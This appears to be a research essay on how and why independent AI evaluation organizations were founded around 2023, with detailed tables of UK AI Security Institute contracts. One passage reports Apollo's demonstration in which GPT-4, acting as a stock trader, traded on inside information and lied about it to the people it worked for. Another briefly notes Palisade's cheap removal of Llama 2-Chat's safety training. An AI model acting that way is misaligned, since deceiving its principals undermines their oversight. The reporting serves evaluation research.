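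So the founders of 2023 were describing a real problem, which outlasted the period. But many real scientific problems never lead anyone to start an organization, so the problem's existence doesn't explain why people started organizations to solve this one, or why they did so in 2023.

### Research need and policy need

The main difficulty for the research-gap view is that a test is only missing if somebody needs it, and in this field the people who needed it were often policymakers. In its first announcement, Apollo already planned to advise on auditing rules. Barnes's plan was more explicit. She wanted to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, persuade friendly developers to adopt them, and then ask governments to "make this mandatory". Apollo described a mature science of evaluation as one that was "ready for law", and wanted researchers to know what lawmakers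 needed.

At least one research gap existed only because of a law. The EU AI Act classes a model as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools. Apollo complained in *The Evals Gap* that these capabilities were still unspecified, which left evaluators guessing at the tests they would need.

Deception, by contrast, would have been a research problem even if no government had shown any interest in AI. Researchers would still have wanted to know whether their safety methods worked, and developers would still have had reason to find out whether a model was deceiving them. Only Apollo's plans to inform lawmakers and help draft rules depended on government interest. That interest made the problem more urgent, and perhaps easier to raise money for.

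The policy need for evaluations also came from developers. *The Evals Gap* begins with the voluntary safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which tie decisions about a model to its test results. Barnes told Filan that the idea of building such policies around points at which a developer would stop scaling up its models came mostly from her team, although Anthropic was also developing its own ideas. At the Bletchley summit, the British government then encouraged developers to adopt similar policies. In this case an evaluator helped create the need for evaluations before a government took up the idea, which counts against the view that demand came first. It also fits less neatly with the picture of evaluators as scientists quietly building instruments.

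Supporters of the research-gap view can answer that an organization can plan to influence policy without expecting to earn money from it. Policy made up about 10% of METR's work in 2024, and one employee did most of it. Barnes likened METR to the people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn, rather than those who write angry letters about it. She also said that people should not think of METR as overseeing developers, because no rule gave it access to their models and it generally worked under confidentiality agreements.

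This answer accounts for money better than it accounts for government attention. Anyone who hopes to influence policy needs a government that is willing to listen, and in 2023 several governments visibly were, which may well have made founding an evaluator more attractive. But a government that is only willing to listen has not bought or required anything, or offered anyone a role. If its attention counts as demand, then government demand also explains most research on climate, medicines and road safety, and we no longer learn much about evaluators in particular by citing it.

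Apollo did want governments to act. In *The Evals Gap*, it called for funding for outside builders of evaluations and complained that, because most testing rested on voluntary commitments, "the incentive to pay for or build evals is small". A year and a half after it started, Apollo evidently didn't think a market for evaluations existed yet.

### What founders' statements can prove

Founders write for particular readers, and each of Apollo's descriptions of itself suits its audience, though none is false. Apollo posted its long announcement on forums where many readers care about catastrophic risk and some give money to reduce it, and it asked them to donate. Those readers would have welcomed its doubts about profit, which the shorter announcement on its own website doesn't discuss (Apollo Research, 2023). When Apollo later answered a request for comments from NIST, it introduced itself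 as an "AI evaluations start-up" and described deception as a key challenge highlighted in President Biden's executive order, which came five months after Apollo had announced its plan to work on deception.

Guide Labs, which builds AI models that people can inspect and debug, is not a third-party evaluator, but its launch post shows the same effect with investors instead of donors. The post announced $9.3 million from venture capitalists and other investors, and cited governments' wish to regulate frontier AI as one reason why demand was growing. Because investors like to hear about demand and donors about neglected problems, the absence of government customers from the founding statements of Apollo and ARC Evals is weaker evidence than it first appears.

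Announcements also leave out some motives. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, a skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls evaluations "an unusually easy type of research to get started" on. Some people may have chosen the field because they could produce results quickly, and justified the choice afterward.

The statements do show which possibilities the founders had considered before they knew how things would turn out. Apollo's founders saw the commercial opportunity in audits and were wary of it. The founders' choices are stronger evidence than their statements because the choices cost them money. Apollo spent scarce funds on interpretability that it could not yet use on the best models, and METR did evaluations without pay.

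Even founders who sincerely wanted to fill research gaps needed donors, though, and the donors may have had other reasons. According to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC Evals because it thought the organization had some of the most promising and direct "paths to impact on AI governance". Longview might have been less enthusiastic if no government had seemed likely to act.

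## Which came first, the organizations or the demand

Founding dates are harder for founders to tailor to an audience than launch posts are. If government demand drew founders in, most should have started their organizations after the demand appeared, or at least after its first signs.

It is unclear when the demand began. The UK government announced its taskforce in a foreign and security policy review in March 2023 and committed £100 million to it on 24 April. On 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce described itself as 18 weeks old, so it dated its start to late June, soon after Hogarth became chair. It named its first outside partners in September. The American institute and the EU's law came later.

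The April announcement is the most useful dividing line because it attached a large sum of money to the plan. Using it favors the conclusion that demand came first, since an evaluator that opened in July 2023 counts as coming after the demand even though there was no known government contract for evaluations at that point.

### The Taskforce's eleven partners

On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced partnerships with ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. It also planned to work with Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and RAND, an American think tank. In an update, the government then added Advai, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, Faculty, an AI consultancy, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Apollo Research and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for managing access to data and models, followed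 on 30 October. OpenMined also published a list of these eleven organizations.

Some of these partners had roles other than testing models. The Center for AI Safety was supposed to connect the Taskforce with other scientists, and OpenMined was supposed to build technical infrastructure for researchers.

Apollo Research is the only one of the eleven organizations that launched after the April announcement. RAND dates from the 1940s. ARC Evals published an update on 17 March 2023 about its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, according to METR's website. Apollo noted in its funding request that summer that Redwood had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later, so Redwood was at least a year old. Faculty's chief executive welcomed the £100 million in the government's press release, so it already existed too.

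The ten-out-of-eleven figure is close to what we should expect whether or not government demand drew new organizations into the work. The Taskforce wanted results to show at a summit on 1 November, so it could only work with organizations that already existed. Anyone who started an evaluator right after the April announcement would have had four and a half months to find colleagues, raise money and build a track record before the first list came out. The list would look much the same even if the announcement had persuaded dozens of people to start evaluators that were not yet ready.

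Influence ran in both directions between the organizations and the government, which a comparison of founding dates misses. People from existing organizations helped advise and staff the Taskforce, the body that would create the demand. Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board while his own organization, ARC, still housed ARC Evals. The Taskforce's researchers included people with experience at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, both of which were also Taskforce partners.

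### The Apollo case

Apollo launched on 29 May 2023, five weeks after the £100 million announcement. That timing makes it the partner most likely to have been founded in response to government demand.

The government's April offer doesn't fit this very well. The money was for infrastructure and public services, where the first pilots were due within six months, and there is no known offer of an evaluation contract from that time. An entrepreneur responding to the announcement would sensibly have sold AI to hospitals and schools. Pieters (2023) shared the news the next day in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Apollo would soon announce itself. Pieters thought the main motive was to "speed up the growth of the UK economy".

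Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had called the safety and reliability of AI systems "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise", which a hopeful reader could have taken as a signal of government interest in safety. But the promise that the Taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research" came in June, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, when Apollo was already open.

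Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, also dates his decision to well before any of this. In December 2023 he said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *AI Deception, Interpretability, and Affordances with Apollo Research CEO Marius Hobbhahn*, that he had committed himself in February, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and had seen only what was public at the time. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked how the founding related to AI companies' promises to let outsiders test their models, Hobbhahn answered that it had "actually nothing to do with the commitments of the different labs". He wasn't asked about governments, but a February decision can't have been a response to an announcement made in March or April.

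Hobbhahn was recalling his decision ten months later, and between February and May he still had to recruit a team of eight and raise money. The government's announcement could have made both easier, as could the release of GPT-4. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* dates its grant of $1,535,480 to June, after the launch. Together with about $500,000 from another funder and some smaller gifts, the grant gave Apollo roughly a year of funding for its existing team. The largest known grant therefore came late enough for government interest to have influenced it, though there is no evidence that it did.

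Apollo's choice of London is also weak evidence that government demand drew it into the work. The government was about to spend its money there, but Tristan Hume, one of Apollo's early donors, saw the city as a place to hire talented people who would struggle to get an American visa.

The dates are more useful for explaining what Apollo did once it existed, since government interest may have changed its work without having caused its founding. Hobbhahn told Labenz that Apollo set out to do mostly research and hadn't really intended to work on governance for the first two years. Then governments became interested in AI safety, and Apollo found that people who had studied its topic for six months already counted as experts. But the launch post of 29 May already promised to help draft auditing rules. If Hobbhahn remembered the February plan correctly, it changed within about three months, during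 which the British announcements were made. He may also have made the story neater in retelling it.

The summit then gave Apollo a deadline and an audience of ministers. For the summit, Apollo built a demonstration in which GPT-4 played a stock trader. Under pressure to perform, the model sometimes traded illegally on inside information and then lied about it to the people it worked for. Labenz pointed out that anybody with an OpenAI account, some skill at writing prompts and a little coding ability could have done the same work. The government therefore wasn't supplying the access to models that small evaluators often lack.

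Apollo Research (2024) reported that, within a year of its founding, it had a contract with the UK institute to build tests for deception and had grown from 7 to 15 staff in about eight months. Government demand could have caused some of that growth.

### Founded before, founded after, or already at work on something else

METR came before the demand, but only if we date it from the start of its work. It began in 2022 as "exploratory work" inside ARC, according to the notice in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, when no government had an institute for testing frontier models. METR's list of updates shows that the team announced its separation from ARC on 19 September 2023, twelve days after the Taskforce named it as a partner, and took its present name on 4 December, a month after the British and American institutes appeared. Recording METR as "founded December 2023" would therefore wrongly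 suggest that government demand created it.

METR now belongs to the American consortium, partners with the UK institute and gives the EU's AI Office technical help. Government demand could have sped up the growth of an organization like this, made independence look safer, or influenced its choice of tests, but it could hardly have led to its founding.

Irregular is the best case for demand having come first. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* dates the Israeli company's founding to 2023. The company database Startupim gives November 2023, the month the UK institute launched. Hogarth listed the company among the institute's partners in February 2024, so if the November date is right, it had a government partner within about three months. If its founders expected the institute to become a customer, that might well be why they started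 the company.

The November date is uncertain, though, because databases of this kind may record when a company registered rather than when its founders began working together. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the UK government, but does not give the order in which they became customers. If a developer paid first, the government was an early customer of a company that would have existed anyway.

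Palisade Research, an American organization that studies dangerous AI abilities, was also new in 2023, and its early work shows how a different event, a company's release of a model, could prompt a founding. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, said in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) that its first papers came out of that summer's session of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The papers showed that a small amount of extra training could cheaply strip the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, Meta's downloadable model. Meta had released the previous Llama only as a base model, with no safety training to remove, so the experiment depended on the release of Llama 2-Chat rather than on government action.

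Palisade's audience included governments. Its hiring notice on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a team of three that makes demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities "to advise policy makers and the public". Policymakers' attention may have made such an organization easier to start, but no government contract is known to have supported Palisade.

Government demand probably had its largest effect on existing organizations that had been doing other work. Trail of Bits had hackers, Gryphon Scientific had biosecurity specialists, and RAND had researchers used to working for governments. Such organizations can move people to a new project in weeks, whereas a founder has to hire them first. The Taskforce added five partners between its two progress reports, which were less than eight weeks apart. That would have been very difficult if it had depended on start-ups.

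The European Commission later hired FAR.AI, which was also an established organization with plenty of other work. FAR.AI announced in its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* that it had won a Commission contract to assess whether AI models increase the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with SaferAI and SecureBio as partners. The same newsletter describes FAR.AI's research and its workshops for scientists and journalists.

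A contract or partnership could have led these existing organizations to take up work on frontier models, which increases the supply of testing just as a new organization would. It may not have been the only reason. In 2023 a security firm could see without a government's help that language models were going to matter to its business, and developers were also hiring testers. But if government money had any effect that year, it was most likely on existing organizations like these rather than on the founding of new ones.

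### Founding dates

The table covers organizations outside government that tested advanced models, or provided tools and expertise for testing them, and whose dates have at least some public support. Where the founding year is uncertain, it gives the date by which the organization evidently existed. It omits Gray Swan, Haize Labs, Transluce and Equistamp because their founding dates and first official work are harder to establish, so it probably undercounts the later group.

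| Organization | Founded, or in existence | First known evaluation work | First known government tie in evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1940s | With the Taskforce, from September 2023 | Taskforce partner, September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Trail of Bits | Before 2023 | Hacking risks, from September 2023 | Taskforce partner, September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| OpenMined | Before 2023 | Infrastructure for safety research, from October 2023 | Taskforce partner, October 2023 | OpenMined |
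| Redwood Research | By mid-2022 | With the Taskforce, from September 2023 | Taskforce partner, September 2023 | Apollo Research; Frontier AI Taskforce |
| METR | 2022 as a team; December 2023 as a separate body | GPT-4 and Claude, reported March 2023 | Taskforce partner, September 2023 | PulseAugur; METR |
| Faculty | By April 2023 | With the Taskforce, by October 2023 | Taskforce partner, by October 2023 | UK government; Frontier AI Taskforce |
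| Apollo Research | Decision February 2023; launch 29 May 2023 | Deception by GPT-4, shown November 2023 | Taskforce partner, October 2023; contract by May 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution; Apollo Research |
| Palisade Research | By 2023 | Removing Llama 2's safety training, summer 2023 | None known | AXRP |
| Irregular | 2023, perhaps November | Tests for the UK institute, by February 2024 | UK institute partner, by February 2024 | CTech; Startupim; Hogarth |
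| FAR.AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | European Commission contract on weapons risks | *From Discovery to Deployment* |

Evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements, so any of them may have started earlier than the date given for its first work.

The table also leaves out groups that failed to get established. If a few engineers had left their jobs in late 2023 because they expected the UK institute to hire them, then given up after waiting a year for a contract, they would be good evidence that government demand draws people in, but they would not appear here. Nor would a team with a good research idea that never found a donor. And because most of the rows come from a government's own list of partners, nearly every organization in the table was bound to have a government tie, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of evaluators needed one.

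### Why order in time is weak evidence

An evaluator founded before there was government demand could still have been founded because of it, if the founders expected it, just as hotels are built ahead of the Olympics.

The demand-side view can explain the early organizations only to the extent that their founders could foresee government demand. When Barnes joined ARC in the summer of 2022, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and nobody could have planned around a British taskforce. She planned to write standards first and then get governments to make them compulsory, which is closer to trying to create demand than to anticipating it. If demand follows from such a plan, the organization is part of its cause, even if it profits later.

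Hobbhahn's case is less clear. By December 2023 he was hoping that the safety institutes would act as intermediaries between developers and auditors, set minimum standards for auditors, and perhaps even pass the developers' money on to them. He thought the institutes had hinted at something like this. Founding an organization with these hopes would count as anticipating demand in the full sense, but Apollo was already six months old, and he mentions no such hopes in his account of February.

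A late founding is no easier to interpret, because several possible causes came within months of each other. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Labenz, who had helped to test it before release, called it a "wake up moment for so many people". The £100 million announcement came in April, Open Philanthropy's grant to Apollo in June and Llama 2 in July. An evaluator founded that autumn might have been responding to the government as a new customer, to alarm about GPT-4, to the chance to study the inner workings of Llama 2, or to a foundation that had started to fund this kind of work.

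An evaluator's founding date is weak evidence of whether government demand led to its founding. In an invented example, if demand were the cause, 80% of founders would start after April 2023 and 20% would start earlier, in anticipation of demand. If research gaps were the cause, 60% would still start after April 2023, because of the new models and grants. Someone who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should put the probability of demand at about 57% after learning that an evaluator started late, or 33% after learning that it started early.

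The early founding is stronger evidence, but only because the example assumes that few founders anticipate demand. If 40% of founders would have started early under either explanation, the date would not help us choose between them. Counting many organizations as separate evidence also adds little when all of their founders were reacting to the same few events.

The view that demand came first is most likely to hold for evaluators founded in 2024 and 2025, though their beginnings are the least well documented. By 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute was publicly seeking an outside partner to work on models' hacking abilities and autonomy, in a procurement notice titled *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Nobody starting an evaluator in May 2023 could have read such a notice.

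## What the UK institute bought, and from whom

The British government's earliest known purchase of evaluations was a contract with the security firm Trail of Bits that ran from 24 July to 21 August 2023. DSIT paid the firm £164,700 to develop tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and published the award on the day the work was due to end (DSIT, 2023). Founders therefore had no proof from official notices that the government would pay outsiders for evaluations until that day, almost three months after Apollo opened.

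The award notices supply some of the sums missing from the Taskforce's lists of partners. Faculty signed a contract for £487,325 on 5 September 2023, which DSIT justified in *AI Safety Research Services* by citing "a unique capability" of the firm. The Taskforce's first list of partners, published two days later, omitted Faculty. An October statement, reposted in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), described the arrangements with Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific as contracts. Notices from 2023 and early 2024 show payments to these three and to Trail of Bits, out of eleven partners in total. Apollo Research also reported a contract, but no known notice names the organization.

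The table lists the known contracts awarded by the institute and by the Taskforce that preceded it. The values are commitments or ceilings, so the government may have spent less. All the entries come from official notices except Pattern Labs' second contract, which the trade publication PublicTechnology reported.

| Date | Supplier | Work | Value | Procedure | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Trail of Bits | Hacking tests | £164,700 | Framework call-off | Not given |
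| September 2023 | Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | Direct award | 1 |
| September 2023 | Trail of Bits | Hacking tests, next phase | £406,100 | Direct award | 1 |
| December 2023 | Advai | Research evaluation and computing | £30,000 | G-Cloud call-off | Not given |
| January 2024 | Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safety guardrails | £255,600 | Direct award | Not given |
| January 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | £155,012, later £232,518 | Direct award | 1 |
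| January 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | £267,618, later £392,487 | Direct award | 1 |
| January 2024 | Pattern Labs | Hacking tests, safeguards and advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | Direct award | 1 |
| January 2024 | Faculty | Research on several kinds of misuse | £1,054,475 | Direct award | 1 |
| January 2024 | FutureHouse | Biology tests for models with tools | £235,084 | Direct award | 1 |
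| February 2024 | Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | £160,750 after amendment | Direct award | Not given |
| April 2024 | Capgemini | Access to AI specialists | Up to £3.6 million | G-Cloud call-off | Not given |
| July 2024 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Purchasing system | 4 |
| 2024 | Pattern Labs | Attacks on models and defenses against them | Nearly £500,000 | Not given | Not given |
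| October 2024 | Faculty | Survey of safeguards | £298,630 | Purchasing system | Not given |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | Running an evaluation fund | £2.3 million | Purchasing system | Not given |
| December 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Capture-the-flag tasks | £545,000 | Purchasing system | Not given |
| December 2024 | Capgemini | Strategic Business Partner | £1.875 million | Purchasing system | Not given |
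| December 2024 | Frontier Economics | Research and analysis over two years | £3 million | Restricted competition | Not given |
| February 2025 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 | Open competition | 3 |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £5 million (first estimate £2.5 million) | Purchasing system | 18 |
| August 2025 | Prolific | Participants for human studies | £5 million | Purchasing system | 2 |
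| October 2025 | SaferAI | Review of the institute's risk methods | £63,543 | Direct award | 1 |
| December 2025 | RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | Purchasing system | Not given |

The list is incomplete. Stotles, a company that collects procurement data, shows two more awards that appear to be the institute's but does not name the winners. One was £289,800 for biology benchmarking, and the other was £220,000 toward a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task.

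Officials also kept the records carelessly. They gave Faculty's largest contract the title "1054475", which is its value in pounds. They filed the capture-the-flag contract under "Surveillance system", misspelled the supplier's name and published the notice in October 2025, ten months after the award. They took almost a year to publish the notice for the Smarter Society fund. Contracts that nobody can find can't have drawn in people from outside the field, though they may have influenced those who heard about them from the institute's staff.

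### Direct awards and "technical reasons"

The institute placed seven of these contracts in January and February 2024, soon after its launch, all without competition. With later amendments, they came to about £2.6 million. Faculty's was by far the largest and covered multimodal models, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), biological data and spear-phishing (BEIS, 2024, a notice that DSIT published under its predecessor's name). The institute hired FutureHouse, a San Francisco research laboratory, to test what models can do in biology when they have tools (DSIT, 2024). It also paid Trail of Bits again, this time to evaluate guardrails (DSIT, 2024). Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, supplied red-teaming with human experts (DSIT, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, 2024).

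A public buyer in Britain normally has to advertise a contract above a certain value, invite bids and score them. In a direct award, it negotiates with a single supplier and publishes a notice afterward. The law permits this only in particular cases. The institute mostly relied on Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which covers work where "competition is absent for technical reasons". The buyer must have no reasonable alternative, and must not have caused the lack of competition by describing the job too narrowly. Officials still enter one bid in the notice, because the chosen supplier's own offer counts.

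DSIT wrote in *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) that the services "can only be supplied by Pattern Labs Tech, Inc. owing to technical reasons". It used the same sentence, with only the name changed, about Rethink Priorities in *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* and about Gryphon in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024).

Read literally, this means that Britain's main buyer of evaluations could find only one capable supplier for each job. That would considerably strengthen the demand-side account, since people have good reason to start a competing organization when a customer has money and only one supplier. It would also fit the government's November 2023 statement that very few private organizations were doing this work.

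But comparing the notices shows that "absence of competition for technical reasons" can't be taken literally. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) declared Trail of Bits the only possible supplier of tests of hacking abilities. Four months later, the department declared Pattern Labs the only possible supplier of "cyber evaluation". Both statements can be true only if each job was quite specific. When DSIT (2025) hired SaferAI, a Paris organization, to review the institute's methods of assessing risk, it gave the same reason again, three months after 18 organizations had bid for a different contract. The phrase is a legal ground that suits a buyer in a hurry, so it doesn't show how thin supply was. In early 2024 it probably meant that officials knew of no second supplier they were willing to wait for.

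Even the label "direct award" is not always reliable. Contracts Finder (2023), one of the two government websites for contract notices, lists the September 2023 Trail of Bits contract as a call-off from a framework, which is a pre-arranged agreement with approved suppliers.

The contract amendments are better evidence about whether suppliers were scarce. DSIT raised the value of Rethink Priorities' contract from £155,012 to £232,518 (DSIT, 2024) and Pattern Labs' from £195,434 to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024). Both increases are exactly 50%. British procurement law allows a buyer in some circumstances to add up to 50% to a contract without a new competition, so the institute seems to have bought as much extra work as that limit allowed. Gryphon's contract grew by 47% (Contracts Finder, 2024). The institute evidently wanted more work from its existing suppliers, perhaps because nobody else could do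 it, or perhaps because extending a contract was easier than finding out whether anyone else could.

These contracts were short. Pattern Labs' lasted twelve weeks, including the extension. At that rate, a full year of work would have brought in over £1.2 million, close to the whole budget of a small evaluator. But a founder cannot safely hire staff for a year on twelve weeks' income.

### Buying from a standing list

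From July 2024 the institute placed most of its evaluation contracts through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that others can apply to join at any time. The Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing agency, runs the list for AI (RM6200). When a department needs something, it sends a specification to suppliers on the list, compares their bids and signs a short order with the winner, under terms the supplier accepted when it joined. Officials call this a "call-off".

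For its safeguards survey, for example, DSIT (2024) wanted a partner to map how attackers might get past the defenses of selected closed-source AI systems. Bidding closed on 16 September 2024, the department chose Faculty on 16 October, and work began on 11 November. The order form, DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024), adds a charge of £298,630 and an end date of 31 March 2025 to the system's standard terms. Faculty's price was near the bottom of the department's range, which went up to £900,000.

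Buying from a list of suppliers suits a young evaluator better than a direct award does, because the evaluator can at least compete, provided it knows about the list and has joined. DSIT explained that Deloitte's first contract, which was bought this way, needed "no opportunity notice", so an organization that had not joined would have learned of the job only after Deloitte had won it. The department also published its notice of the £5 million contract in July 2025 two days after signing. That notice was evidence that the government was buying evaluations, but it came too late for anyone to bid.

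Some call-offs involve no rival bids. DSIT (2025) describes the procedure behind the £545,000 capture-the-flag contract as "a mini-competition or direct purchase", without specifying which. The institute wanted tasks that would separately test each ability a model would need to carry out a cyberattack.

G-Cloud, another standing arrangement, is meant for cloud computing. BEIS used it to buy Advai's £30,000 of work as "cloud hosting". In April 2024 the institute used its "cloud support" section for DSIT's *Generative AI Delivery Partner*, under which Capgemini was to give the institute access to AI specialists inside and outside the firm. The institute would order each piece of work separately, up to a total of £3.6 million before tax. This suited a buyer that expected its needs to change every few months, but a small evaluator could earn some of the money only if Capgemini or the institute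 thought to bring it in.

### Four bids, three bids, eighteen bids

The number of bids is public for three evaluation contracts that suppliers competed for. Four suppliers bid for Deloitte's £400,000 contract of July 2024, and three bid for its £950,000 contract of February 2025. Eighteen bid for the contract on hacking and autonomy that Rethink Priorities UK won in July 2025, and 13 of those were small or medium-sized firms, according to the AI Security Institute's notice.

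The market appears to have grown. In early 2024 the institute approached suppliers one at a time. Eighteen months later, 18 organizations bid to do frontier model research for it, and it turned 17 away. At the least, all 18 thought they had a chance and were willing to spend time on a bid. The scoring may also have encouraged small expert teams, since quality counted for 70% of the marks, price for 20% and benefits to society for 10%.

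But the three competitions were for different work. Under DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte had to write questions and tasks in chemistry and biology, draw up marking schemes, and provide experts to take the tests for comparison and grade the models' answers. DSIT also asked for help with human uplift studies and with checking automated graders in a tender for similar work, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*. A bidder needs scientists for this, and perhaps a laboratory. Testing for hacking and autonomy takes programmers and security specialists, whom thousands of firms employ. The July 2025 contract was also worth over five times as much as the one in February and more than twelve times as much as the one the previous July, so more firms would have found it worth a bid even if none of them was new.

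The two chemistry and biology competitions are the nearest thing to a repeated measurement. Bids fell from four to three while the contract value more than doubled. The second contract went through an open procedure, in which any supplier may bid, so the fall can't be explained by newcomers missing from the list. Two competitions are too few to show that the pool of suppliers was shrinking, but there was no surge of new biology evaluators in the months between them.

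For hacking tests, the bid counts from the contracts of 2023 and early 2024 are useless for comparison. Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs are each listed with one bid because the institute asked nobody else. Those single bids were a legal formality, so graphing them alongside the real counts of 4, 3 and 18 would be misleading. The most useful count would have been the one for the capture-the-flag contract of December 2024, because the work was similar, but DSIT didn't publish it.

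A large contract doesn't always attract many bidders, either. In August 2025 DSIT (2025) offered £5 million for recruiting participants for about 20 human uplift studies, averaging 200 people each, and for 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000. It received two bids, and Prolific, which recruits people for online research, won. Few firms can supply participants on that scale, and the money didn't bring in new ones before the deadline.

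None of this shows that anyone founded an evaluator. The label "small or medium-sized" doesn't indicate a firm's age, and DSIT applied it inconsistently, recording Faculty as a large firm in September 2023, a small or medium one in January 2024 and a large one again that autumn. The 13 smaller bidders of July 2025 might include evaluators started in 2024 by people who had seen the institute buying, or they might equally be ten-year-old security firms that had begun advertising AI services. The department named only the winner, which had already held two of the institute's contracts. The founding dates of the 17 losing bidders, which are not public, would be some of the best evidence on whether government demand drew new organizations into the work.

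### The bounty and the grant funds

Individuals as well as organizations could earn money from the institute through its bounty. In autumn 2024 AISI invited them to build tests of models' ability to act on their own, for example by copying themselves across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and recover from mistakes. Applicants for the test bounty submitted a design. If the institute approved the design, they received £2,000 for computing costs and had until mid-March 2025 to build the test, with feedback from the staff. They received the full payment only if the finished test met the institute's criteria.

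The institute offered £100–200 per hour of development for a successful task, or about £3,000–15,000 in all, with more for exceptional work. That implies roughly 15 to 150 hours per task. The institute extended its first deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than it had expected.

The bounty paid well for a freelance engineer or a doctoral student, but too little to sustain an organization. The hypothetical evaluator with costs of £1.5 million a year would have had to complete 100 tasks at the top of the usual range to cover them, and the program lasted one winter. Applicants also bore the risk, since a test that failed the criteria earned nothing beyond the computing money. I expect the bounty appealed mostly to people who already had a salary and to existing evaluators with a half-built task. It could still have led indirectly to new organizations, because the institute offered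 to match applicants who had similar ideas, and people who built a test together might have decided to keep working together.

The bounty may have been paid from a fund run by Smarter Society, a small British company. DSIT hired the company in October 2024 to administer money for outside evaluations, because the institute wanted to "massively increase" the number it had (DSIT, 2025). The fund was also meant to cover tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and of how people get around those refusals. The contract ended in March 2025, two weeks after the deadline for bounty submissions, which suggests a link, though DSIT doesn't say so. If the whole £2.3 million had gone on bounties at the usual rates, it would have bought about 150 to 770 tasks, a considerable amount of work for outsiders. However, the recipients are unnamed and Smarter Society's fee is undisclosed.

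The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £5 million, awarded larger grants of £50,000–200,000 for research on AI security, including new evaluations. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants had to belong to a university or non-profit, which excluded companies such as Pattern Labs. The institute paid monthly in arrears as projects reached their milestones, and gave advances only in exceptional circumstances. A new charity without savings would have struggled to pay its staff for the first month. Applications closed in August, according to DSIT (2025).

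The largest grant would cover about 13% of the invented evaluator's costs. With £1.2 million from donors, the founder would still be £0.1 million short after receiving it. With £1.45 million from donors, even the smallest grant would close the gap, provided it paid for research the evaluator already planned to do. But the institute asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", and extra research usually adds costs. A grant on these terms can pay for a new project at an existing organization, but it is badly suited to funding the organization itself.

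The institute's other grants were further from evaluation. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported an initial £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, for research into how society can withstand the risks of AI, with up to £200,000 for each project. The institute chose 20 projects. In 2025 it gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million through its Alignment Project, and private investors offered to back commercial ideas alongside it. A £1 million grant could easily start a small organization, but this money was for making AI systems controllable, not for testing them.

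### Which suppliers got the money

Sorting the contracts by type of supplier takes some judgment. The amounts below use the latest known values.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| New evaluators | Pattern Labs | About £0.8 million |
| Fiscal sponsor | Rethink Priorities | £3.3–5.8 million |
| Consultancies that built tests or did research on models | Deloitte, Faculty | £3.2 million |
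| Specialists from other fields | Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific, FutureHouse, Turing Innovations, Advai | £1.6 million |
| Fund administrator | Smarter Society | £2.3 million, mostly to pass on |
| Research and support services | Capgemini, Prolific, Frontier Economics, RAND Europe, SaferAI | Up to £13.9 million |

Research and support services take up about half of the total. For example, DSIT (2025) hired Frontier Economics, an economics consultancy, for two years of "research and analysis" and did not mention testing models. DSIT (2026) described RAND Europe's job as developing ways to monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure. Capgemini's two contracts are worth up to £5.5 million, including £1.875 million for the one in which the institute wrote about stimulating the market.

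Excluding support services and the fund, the contracts for tests and closely related research total £8.9 million, or £11.4 million if the July 2025 contract runs to its full £5 million. Pattern Labs, the only clearly new evaluator among the named suppliers, won 7–9% of that total. FutureHouse was also young, but it mainly built AI for biology, and including it would raise the new evaluators' total to only about £1 million.

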